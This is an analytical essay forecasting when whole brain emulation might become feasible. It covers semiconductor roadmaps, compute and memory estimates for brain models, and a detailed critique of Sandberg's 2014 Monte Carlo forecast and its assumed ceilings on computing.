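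For decades manufacturers offset the rising price of their printing machines by making them faster. The newest type, High-NA, costs about $400 million, and Tom's Hardware gives its speed as just over 200 wafers an hour. The best machines of the previous type print 230. The new machine saves money by printing some fine patterns in one pass instead of two, which at best halves the work on those layers. Factories have also become very expensive. In July 2026 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC announced a further $100 billion of investment in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026).

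Memory is improving even more slowly, with DRAM density now doubling only about once a decade. In 2026 demand from AI data centres exceeded supply and raised hardware prices. If supply catches up, as it did after the shortage of 2016 to 2018, this is an ordinary shock rather than a break in the trend, and it changes a forecast little. A 50 percent rise in the price of a whole machine delays an emulation by 0.18 of the time that computing per dollar takes to improve tenfold, or about a year and a half if that time is 8.2 years. Recovery may be slower this time because manufacturers cannot get much more memory from each wafer and have to build factories instead.

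### How far ahead the industry plans

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, and its public schedule extends three years ahead. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) reports that TSMC plans volume production of a process called A14 in 2028 and of two more, A13 and A12, in 2029. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation, build the capacity and reach large-scale production. The processes of the early 2030s must therefore already be in development.

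The detailed plans that reach furthest ahead come from imec, where rival chip makers and their suppliers do early research together. Its 2026 roadmap reaches a generation called A3 in 2038, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). For each generation, the roadmap gives the distance between neighbouring gates and the height of a standard cell, the basic block of a logic circuit. Multiplying these two lengths gives a rough measure of the area that a given piece of logic takes up.

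| Generation | Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

If the industry meets every target, logic density will rise 3.2-fold in 12 years. At that rate, it doubles every seven years and takes about 23 years to increase tenfold. Doubling every 2.2 years would have given a 44-fold increase over the same 12 years.

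These numbers suggest that transistor costs can fall only slowly, if at all. If the price of a finished wafer stays the same, the cost of a logic transistor falls by about 9 percent a year, compared with 39 percent in the historical record. If wafer prices rise by 10 percent a year, the cost per transistor does not fall. A forecaster who uses the 8.2-year GPU trend expects price-performance to improve 29-fold by 2038. Higher density can supply about a factor of three, so the remaining factor of nine has to come from better chip designs, lower precision, stacking or smaller profit margins.

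Even these targets may be too early. In 2021, the industry's shared roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, forecast wires with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres in 2028. By 2025 the forecast had moved to 2033, so the milestone was further away than it had been four years earlier. The date slipped partly because engineers found easier ways to save space, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip, so the delay is not purely a failure.

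The expected arrival date of the next major design has moved as well. This design, the CFET, stacks the two transistors of a CMOS pair on top of each other instead of placing them side by side. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* gives 2028, and the earlier roadmap to 2036 gives about 2032. By mid-2026 imec expected it around 2033. In November its chief executive said that real commercial use would not come until 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026).

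An emulation date of 2050 is 12 years beyond A3, and 2068, the 2008 estimate of when commodity computers could run an electrophysiological model, is 30 years beyond it. Some imec timelines run to 2041 or 2046, but Mujtaba notes that the dates in the longer one mark the end of development, not the start of production. The roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom had in 2008 looked 15 years ahead, about as far as the industry's roadmaps look today, and forecasters have only the trend to rely on beyond that.

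### Failed predictions of the end

People have wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement that put it below 2 percent. Constantin calculated that GPT-5 would not arrive until 2040 if memory bandwidth kept to its slow trend and engineers found no way around the problem, but also listed several possible ways around it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The example shows why a bottleneck in one component is a poor guide to the whole system.

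This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date for the trend's end, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the end is near. If a trend stops only once, all predictions that it would have stopped by now will have been wrong, whether it has five years left or fifty. The record also leaves out the warnings that came true, such as those about clock speed.

*The pace of progress, 4 years later* revisits a 2021 argument against the pessimists, which claimed that density was still growing steadily, that stacking could add orders of magnitude more, and that physical limits were far away. It concludes that the evidence on density "certainly favours Moore hitting issues", and expresses regret at not having foreseen how serious the problem with SRAM would be. Other claims held up better. AI chips had become so much faster that it was hard to tell how much of the gain came from smaller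 transistors, and DRAM had improved slightly more than expected.

快科技 reports that Huawei raised the transistor density of a phone processor by 53.5 percent in 2026 by stacking its logic in layers. Manufacturers still have to make each layer, so the saving in cost is smaller than the gain in density.

### Whether another technology will take over

Sandberg and Bostrom extended the trend mainly because it had continued through earlier changes of technology. Two successful changes, to transistors and then to integrated circuits, are a small sample. The sample is also chosen with hindsight, because computing attracts attention for having kept improving. A fairer sample would include every case in which part of a computer reached a limit and needed a replacement. For example, nothing has replaced rising clock speeds in two decades. Many new kinds of memory were competing to replace DRAM in 2021,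 but little has been heard of most of them since the best-known, 3D XPoint, failed.

The 2021 forecasts, by their author's own account, overestimated how much it helps to have ten possible solutions to one problem. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one would succeed 65 percent of the time. But candidates often fail for the same reasons, such as being too hard to manufacture in bulk or arriving too late to catch up with an established product. Epoch AI similarly argues that any rival to transistors has to match decades of investment before it can compete.

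The current candidates are at an early stage. Imec's September 2026 article *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that the centre raised the share of working lower transistors in its test CFETs from 45 to 85 percent. Another option replaces the silicon channel with a sheet of material a few atoms thick. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML made such transistors on a full-size wafer with standard production tools, and that 94 percent of them worked. At a 6 percent failure rate, nearly five billion of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would be broken. Early yields usually improve a great deal, but no company has announced a date for mass-producing even the CFET.

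Both designs are also still CMOS. They could allow density to keep rising into the 2040s, but they erase information as today's chips do, so the estimated limit on energy efficiency still applies. More radical alternatives have other problems. Optical switches, for example, can be very fast, but the channels that guide the light are hundreds of nanometres wide, so the switches cannot be packed as densely as transistors.

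The past changes are a reason to expect some further progress after silicon transistors stop shrinking, but growth in the 2008 data is too uneven to provide a rate for it. The break in single-threaded performance shows that progress can slow far more than it did in those data. For dates after about 2040, a forecaster has better reason to treat the growth rate as unknown than to extend today's rate with a wider margin of error.

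## How much computing an emulation needs

Estimates of how much computing a brain model needs differ by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail affects its behaviour, and each finer level of detail multiplies the number of calculations. Plausible growth rates for computing vary much less, by a factor of two or three.

### Counting the operations

The next table gives the three numbers that Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied together in 2008 for each of six levels of detail.

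| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per part | Updates per second | Product (FLOP/s) | Their figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 1 | 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spiking neural network | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
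| Metabolism | 10<sup>18</sup> concentrations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10<sup>21</sup> quantities | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Single molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The spiking network's inputs multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, ten times the 10<sup>18</sup> that Sandberg and Bostrom give. Using the higher figure would move their date for commodity computers from 2042 to 2049. But their count of 10<sup>15</sup> connections is at the top of the range of estimates that Zanichelli and colleagues report for the whole brain, 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* gives a best guess of about 2,000 synapses per neuron, or 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> in total.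 With that count the product is 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the original figure is reasonable even though it doesn't follow from its inputs.

The electrophysiological figure, by contrast, is too high. It is based on a thousand operations to simulate one compartment for a millisecond, which already includes ten updates. Multiplying by 10<sup>4</sup> updates a second counts those ten twice. There are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so the demand should be 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. When both rows are recalculated from their stated inputs, electrophysiology needs 100 times as much computing as spiking neurons, instead of 10,000 times.

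Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar slip in an appendix, where they say that an electrophysiological model needs 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits of memory. But their inputs are 10<sup>15</sup> compartments with 14 one-byte values each, which makes 1.12 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or 14 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the larger number in 2025 as the top of the range for storage.

### Why the range stays so wide

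The range usually quoted for a human brain, 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s, comes from the first five rows of the table. Zanichelli and colleagues still gave it in 2025 and called hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Other estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected are spread almost as widely, mainly because researchers counted different things. Moravec scaled up from the image processing in the retina and got about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. Thagard allowed for computation by individual proteins and got 10<sup>23</sup>. Tuszynski counted the building blocks of microtubules, the scaffolding inside cells, and got 10<sup>28</sup>.

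The best argument for including chemistry in an emulation is that it affects learning and mood. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written partly with AI, points out that antidepressants change emotional processing, that benzodiazepines impair memory, and that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. A model without the relevant chemistry might think normally for a few minutes and then behave less and less like the person it copies. The brain's second-to-second workings seem sturdier, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

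Even if an emulation needs the chemistry, it might need less computing than the table lists. The metabolic row is based on updating every concentration 10,000 times a second, as often as the voltages, but many of the processes behind lasting memory take minutes or hours. If one update a second were enough for them, that row would fall from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

The single-molecule level is the least likely to matter in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds and reach a few microseconds at best, but the channels in a neuron's membrane can take milliseconds or longer to open. They expect such simulations to supply numbers for simpler neuron models, but never to emulate a whole brain.

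### The 2025 estimates

For each of two models, Zanichelli and colleagues count the operations in the equations for one neuron and one synapse, then multiply by the numbers of neurons and synapses. In the simpler model, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold, which takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. In the more complex model, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion currents, and each compartment takes a few hundred to over a thousand operations per millisecond. The synapses in this model also weaken with use and then recover.

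Zanichelli and colleagues found that a modern GPU could run a worm or fly brain, that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and that a human brain would need one of the largest AI clusters. Neither of the two models behind these estimates can form new long-term memories, and both leave out hormones, other slow chemical signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells. The estimates also exclude the computing needed to fit a model to experimental data before it runs, for which the researchers found no reliable general figure.

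Schons, who led the work, estimates that emulating a mouse brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The 2026 memo gives 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s for a human brain with the more complex neurons. These figures imply that a human brain needs 140,000 times as much computing as a mouse brain, although it has only about 1,200 times as many neurons. The mismatch is probably because the two estimates are based on different ways of updating synapses.

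A time-based simulation updates every synapse at every step, typically 10,000 times a second. An event-driven one updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest. In the memo's figure, synapses account for 98 percent of the operations. Removing them leaves about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the neurons, which is close to what the mouse figure implies when scaled up by the number of neurons. The memo itself settles on 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> after allowing for event-driven synapses, lower precision and the extra cost of learning. (Event-driven methods save less when many neurons fire at once, because keeping track of the events takes time too.)

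This is more than 10,000 times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's 10<sup>22</sup>, although both models use compartments with ion currents. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 and Zanichelli and colleagues assume five, which, together with slightly different neuron counts, accounts for a factor of about 2,300. The double-counted updates account for another factor of ten. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations, but they also say that a highly detailed model could need hundreds, so two models that are both labeled "electrophysiology" can need very different amounts of computing.

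### Matching the brain's abilities

Carlsmith (2020) arrived at much lower numbers in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, but he was estimating how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. An AI system can do that without working like a brain or reproducing anyone's memories or personality.

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the human brain's task performance takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. His range came mainly from asking how closely a model must follow the brain's mechanisms to perform as well, so it overlaps with estimates for simple emulations. An event-driven spiking network with 1.7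 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, ten operations per spike and the resting firing rates above needs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. But a model that performs as well as people in general could still fail as a copy of one person, so using Carlsmith's figure to forecast emulation will probably give too early a date.

Carlsmith's argument from the brain's energy use does bear on emulation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's principle lets it erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second at body temperature. If the brain's useful computing consists of steps that erase information, a model that needs 10<sup>30</sup> or 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s must use nearly all of them to simulate physical detail that doesn't affect the result. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, and it doesn't identify which details a model can leave out, but it is a good reason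 to give the top half of the range much less weight than the bottom half.

### What ignorance costs in years

Each factor of ten in the uncertainty about the brain makes the forecast date uncertain by the time computing takes to grow tenfold. The following figures give that uncertainty in years on the 2008 supercomputer trend and on the 2006 to 2021 trend for all GPUs.

| Unknown | Orders of magnitude | Years at a decade time of 3.7 | Years at a decade time of 8.2 |
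|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons or electrophysiology, recalculated | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 or 10,000 compartments per neuron | 3.4 | 12 | 28 |
| Spiking neurons or electrophysiology, as published | 4 | 15 | 33 |
| The whole range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> | 15 | 56 | 123 |

The more slowly hardware improves, the more uncertainty about the brain adds to uncertainty about the date. On the trend Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for, a factor of 100 in the computing required changes the date by seven years. On the GPU trend it changes the date by 16 years, more than twice the typical error in forecasts of transistor prices 50 years ahead. An experiment showing that five compartments are enough would bring the date forward by 28 years on the GPU trend, compared with 12 on the faster trend.

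### Memory and communication

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic, but memory has also limited brain models. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so he had the computer regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. In 2005, his 27 processors took 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks, to simulate one second of activity.

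Memory has since become much cheaper, but accessing data has not become much faster. In the 2008 data, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years and access speed grew tenfold every 18.9 years. At those rates, a dollar buys about 8,700 times as much memory by the time access is ten times as fast. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulations might have to run on many small processors, each with its own memory.

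More recent figures show the same imbalance. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown threefold, the rate at which chips read memory 1.6-fold, and the rate at which they exchange data 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 4.2, 9.8 and 13.7 years, respectively. Japan's Earth Simulator had about 0.25 bytes of memory for each FLOP/s in 2004, while El Capitan has about 0.003.

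An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes in memory and reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading its whole memory once takes 24 milliseconds. A time-based simulation that fills the memory has to read all of it for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so it would run about 240 times slower than a living brain, however fast the chip did its arithmetic. Event-driven methods avoid most of this reading, but the computer must still store every synapse, including the idle ones.

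The memo estimates that the more complex human model takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. Holding it would require 38,000 to 63,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. (The memo gives 10,000 to 40,000, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures unless the data can be compressed.) The arithmetic would need only 4,500 to 15,000, assuming each performs 67 trillion operations a second. Memory therefore makes the machine 2.5 to 14 times larger, which delays the date by three to nine years if hardware improves tenfold every 8.2 years. Chips with 288 gigabytes narrow the gap, since 10,000 to 17,000 of them would hold the model. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects a human brain to need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest neurons, and these would spend most of their time moving data.

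A project can buy more memory, but adding chips doesn't shorten the communication delay between them. All the chips have to finish one time step and exchange spikes before they start the next. At the speed of a living brain, they have 100 microseconds for each step. At 100 times that speed, they would have one microsecond, about as long as a single round trip across the network. According to the memo, the practical limit is around five times the speed of a living brain. This limit hardly affects the date of the first emulation, but it does affect forecasts that assume emulations will soon think thousands of times faster than people.

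### The largest simulations so far

On paper, El Capitan can already run the more complex human model. The model needs at most 5 petabytes of memory and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, and El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes and a measured speed of 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. But on the benchmark that depends on moving data, it reaches only about 1 percent of its measured speed. If a brain model ran that inefficiently, simulating one second of brain activity would take 17 to 57 seconds.

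Actual simulations have been slower still, even with simpler neurons. The first two rows below come from Sandberg and Bostrom's list of large simulations and the last two from Zanichelli and colleagues. The slowdown is the number of seconds the machine takes to simulate one second. Dividing the number of synapses by the slowdown gives a rough estimate of how many the machine could simulate in real time.

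| Machine | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown | Synapses in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 27 processors | 2005 | 100 billion | 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.2 million | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Blue Gene/L, 4,096 processors | 2007 | 8 million | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 10 | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 578 | 9 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
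| Chinese cluster, 14,012 GPUs | 2024 | 86 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 65–119 | 4–7 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a brain is to emulate. The K computer simulated the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, but its model had only about 80 synapses per neuron. The 2024 simulation by a team at Fudan University covered the whole brain, but it had fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, less than a third of Schons's best guess for a real brain. The team also estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells.

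The more detail a simulation includes for each neuron, the smaller the brain it can simulate. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model that follows electrical signals through the branches of each neuron. The model's developers are now moving from single brain areas to the entire mouse brain, and a human model is a long-term goal.

From 2007 to 2024, the number of synapses that the largest machines could simulate in real time grew 80- to 150-fold, or tenfold every eight or nine years. This is close to the GPU price trend, but the evidence for the rate is weak because it comes from only two simulations, with different budgets and neuron models. Simulating a brain with 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses in real time requires another 230- to 425-fold increase. If capacity grows tenfold every 8.2 years, a machine like the 2024 one would achieve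 this with simple neurons in the mid-2040s. Better software could bring the date forward without new hardware, because neuroscientists have only recently begun to use GPUs on a large scale, while AI companies have spent a decade learning to use thousands of them at once efficiently.

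## Combining the uncertainties into a range of dates

To get a range of dates, a forecaster has to combine the ranges for the growth of computing, the speed an emulation needs and the budget. Using the worst value of every input gives a far too pessimistic date, because the worst values seldom occur together. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the date those values imply, and repeating this many thousands of times. The share of runs that give a date before 2060 is the estimated probability of emulation before 2060.

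Suppose, for example, that the gap is equally likely to be 3 or 7 orders of magnitude, and the decade time is equally likely to be 4 or 8 years. The four combinations give waits of 12, 24, 28 and 56 years, each with a probability of 25 percent. The average inputs, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude and a decade time of 6 years, give a single estimate of 30 years. Three of the four waits are shorter than that, and the fourth is nearly twice as long.

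### The five draws in Sandberg's model

Sandberg's 2014 simulation applies this method to brain emulation. It ran 100,000 scenarios, each with five random draws.

1. **Level of detail.** The draw centres on fairly detailed electrophysiology, the consensus of an earlier expert workshop, with a spread of about one level. The level determines the computing speed the emulation needs.
2. **Budget.** The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing. Every tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million comes up as often as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
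3. **Computing curve.** Sandberg resampled a long record of computing speed per dollar that Koh and Magee had published in 2006, using the bootstrapping method described earlier. He then fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises and eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget buys the necessary speed on this curve.
4. **Scanning date.** Serious research starts at a random time in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
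5. **Neuroscience date.** Learning to turn a scan into a working model begins at the same time, but the time it takes has a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation becomes possible when the last of three requirements is met: hardware, scanning and neuroscience. In one hypothetical scenario, research starts in 2027, scanning succeeds in 2039, the hardware is ready in 2048 and neuroscience succeeds in 2062. The emulation date is 2062, and the scenario counts as limited by neuroscience because cheaper computers would not have made emulation possible any sooner.

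With 100,000 runs, random sampling shifts the percentages by only about 0.3 points. More runs would reduce this error, but they wouldn't improve the guesses behind the dates. For example, the scanning dates average about 2041 because the 30-year window adds 15 years on average and the scanning work, with negative draws made positive, adds another 12.

### The results and the condition attached to them

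Sandberg estimated a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2064 "if it ever arrives". The middle half of the dates in his scenarios ran from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4 percent fell before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

The median of 2064 leaves out the 20 percent of scenarios in which the computing curve levelled off too low for the project ever to get enough hardware. With those scenarios included, the probability of emulation by 2064 is half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, and it doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2072.

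Even the 40 percent estimate is conditional on emulation being possible in principle. Sandberg left out the chance that brains are not computable, or that no scan can capture the relevant details, because he saw no way to estimate that chance. For a reader who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that emulation is possible, the estimate falls from 40 percent to 28 percent.

Earlier versions of the paper used a different record of computing prices, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. Sandberg kept those results in an appendix and added a version in which computing grows exponentially with no ceiling. The last row of the table counts the scenarios that never succeed.

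| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Koh and Magee data, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last to arrive | 56% | 32% | most scenarios |
| Never enough hardware | 20% | 51% | none |
| Chance of emulation by the median date | 40% | about 25% | 50% |

The Nordhaus data produce an earlier median than the first dataset but a much lower chance of success. The earlier median is a selection effect, because the median counts only scenarios that succeed, and when computing levels off early, those that would have succeeded late never do. By 2064 the chance of emulation is 40 percent with the first dataset and somewhat under 30 percent with the Nordhaus data, although the Nordhaus data look more optimistic if only the medians are compared. With the Nordhaus data, the chance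 never exceeds 50 percent.

### The forecast for 2100

The two datasets describe the same history but give very different forecasts for 2100. With the Koh and Magee data, Sandberg's median is 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> MIPS per dollar, and the 90 percent interval runs from 1.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 3.0 × 10<sup>46</sup>, about 37 orders of magnitude. With the Nordhaus data, the median is about a trillion times lower, and the interval covers 14 orders of magnitude.

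The next table converts these numbers into what the hardware for an electrophysiological emulation at 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second would cost in 2100, counting one instruction as one operation.

| Data | Low end of the interval | Median | High end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | $7.7 million | $0.00001 | $3 × 10<sup>−31</sup> |
| Nordhaus | $130 billion | $16 million | $0.002 |

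Neither extreme is very useful as a forecast. At the low end of the Nordhaus interval, a dollar in 2100 buys about 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second, roughly what the better-value chips of 2025 already deliver per dollar. At the high end of the Koh and Magee interval, it buys 3 × 10<sup>52</sup>, more than 50 times what Lloyd's quantum bound allows for a kilogram of matter.

The Koh and Magee median is also hard to believe. If every operation erases one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit implies that a dollar's worth of this hardware would draw at least 2.2 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost over $200 an hour. Only reversible computing could avoid this. Sandberg also simulated energy efficiency and noticed that his scenarios began to approach or pass Landauer's limit after 2050. But he drew the energy and hardware scenarios independently and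 left energy costs out when calculating the emulation date, so an energy limit never delays emulation in his model.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Most of the spread in 2100 comes from uncertainty about where the curves level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why a record of growth says so little about this. Their standard example is the logistic curve, on which a quantity y grows at the rate

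growth per year = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, the term in brackets is very close to 1, so growth is almost exactly exponential.

Suppose y is now 1 and k is 0.50 a year, the rate for transistor prices. If the ceiling is 100, y currently grows at 0.495 a year. If the ceiling is 100,000, it grows at 0.499995. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold therefore changes the current growth rate by only 0.005. Yearly shocks in transistor prices have a standard deviation of 0.24, so it would take about 2,300 years of data to reduce the standard error of the average growth rate to 0.005.

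Sandberg and colleagues add that the problem can remain even with perfect data. Some quantities may grow exactly exponentially until they reach half of their ceiling, then begin to slow. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so no number of measurements can distinguish them. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve can estimate the ceiling, but the estimate comes from the assumed shape. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) assumes the logistic shape is correct and still reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop partway up the curve.

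Unlike this example, the 2014 model applies the S-shape to the logarithm of computing per dollar. On that scale the historical record covers more of the climb, but evidently not enough, since small changes in the resampled data move the 2100 forecast by dozens of orders of magnitude.

The fitted curves also tend to put the bend too early and the ceiling too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they usually place the bend close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Forecasts of peak oil have been wrong in the same way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts put the peak soon after they were made, while production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the bend as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly.

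Their preferred remedy is to use knowledge of the process from outside the data. In one test, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy points on the early part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test rather favoured the method, because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. The equivalent for computing is to take the ceiling from engineering estimates, such as the efficiency limit of CMOS, and use the price record only for the growth rate.

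### Hanson's objection to a permanent floor

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to its ceiling on computing per dollar, which is equivalent to a floor under the cost of computing. He accepted that physical quantities have limits and that costs may fall more slowly in future. But he found it very hard to believe that costs would soon stop falling forever, especially while artificial computing remained far more expensive than biological brains, which seem a long way from the best possible design. In the version he read, which used the Nordhaus data, costs were close to the floor by about 2040.

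Hanson also objected to the budgets. A project in the model can spend at most $1 billion, whether the year is 2030 or 2300. He pointed out that this seems to imply an end to economic growth.

At the median Nordhaus ceiling, an electrophysiological emulation costs $16 million, and 40 percent of the budgets the model draws are smaller than that. In the model, those projects never succeed. If budgets instead grew with the economy at 3 percent a year, a project that began with $1 million could afford the hardware 93 years after prices stopped falling. Many of the scenarios recorded as "never" would then succeed, but late.

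The floor is partly defensible because emulation may be a wasteful way to compute. An emulation that needs the chemistry of the cell has to calculate the behaviour of proteins, which a brain gets just by containing them. That calculation could remain more expensive than a biological brain for a very long time, even if other kinds of artificial intelligence became cheaper than people. This makes a high floor more plausible for the most detailed levels of emulation, but it doesn't justify assuming that budgets never grow.

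Sandberg called the ceiling a pessimistic assumption, since a rich enough civilization could afford enormous computing power. He also warned against reading the 20 percent as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation never happens. Hanson's objection is strongest against the 20 and 51 percent figures and weaker against the early dates, which come from scenarios in which the ceiling was never an obstacle.

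### Why the version without a ceiling is later

Removing the ceiling lets every scenario in Sandberg's appendix eventually succeed, but it also moves the median date from 2064 to 2115.

The reason is that a single straight line through the logarithms of the whole record averages the slow early decades with the speed-up after 2000, so it continues into the future at the slower long-run rate. An S-curve can fit both the slow early growth and the faster recent growth, and it continues at the faster rate for some decades before levelling off. Most of the S-curve scenarios that reach their target do so in those decades.

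The choice of shape moves the median by 51 years, nearly twice the width of the middle half of either forecast. Neither range reflects this uncertainty, because each is calculated as if its shape were certain. Arrival before 2100 looks likely to a reader who sees only the first range and unlikely to one who sees only the second.

The comparison also changes both the ceiling and the recent growth rate. A forecaster could remove only the ceiling by letting the line bend around 2000 and extending the steeper part after the bend. Sandberg considered this but was wary of it, because someone free to place a bend near the end of the data can produce almost any future rate.

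On the main trends since 2006, chips have taken 5.7 to 9.8 years to improve tenfold, compared with 3.5 years in the fastest stretch of the 2008 data. The speed-up that makes the S-curves reach their targets early has therefore mostly not lasted. This favours a slope closer to the long-run one, but doesn't show whether there is a ceiling.

### A possible mix-up of units

The version with the Koh and Magee data may overstate how much computing an emulation needs. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than 10<sup>27</sup> MIPS, which he equates roughly with modelling the brain's proteins. But the 2008 estimate for proteins was 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP/s, or about 10<sup>20</sup> MIPS. The figures would nearly agree if the 10<sup>27</sup> were in operations per second instead of millions of operations per second.

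This could be a slip in the description alone, but two of the results are also easier to explain if the simulation compared FLOP/s with MIPS:

- By 2100, 95 percent of the computing curves make an electrophysiological emulation affordable for less than $8 million. Yet 20 percent of scenarios never get enough hardware. Draws of more demanding levels account for some of these failures, but probably not for all of them.
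- In the version without a ceiling, hardware usually arrives last, in about 2115. At the commodity price the 2008 formula gives for 2014, a middling budget of $32 million was seven orders of magnitude short of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. Closing that gap in 101 years implies a decade time of 14 years, much slower than any period in Sandberg and Bostrom's data. If the target were a million times higher, the decade time would be an ordinary 7.8 years.

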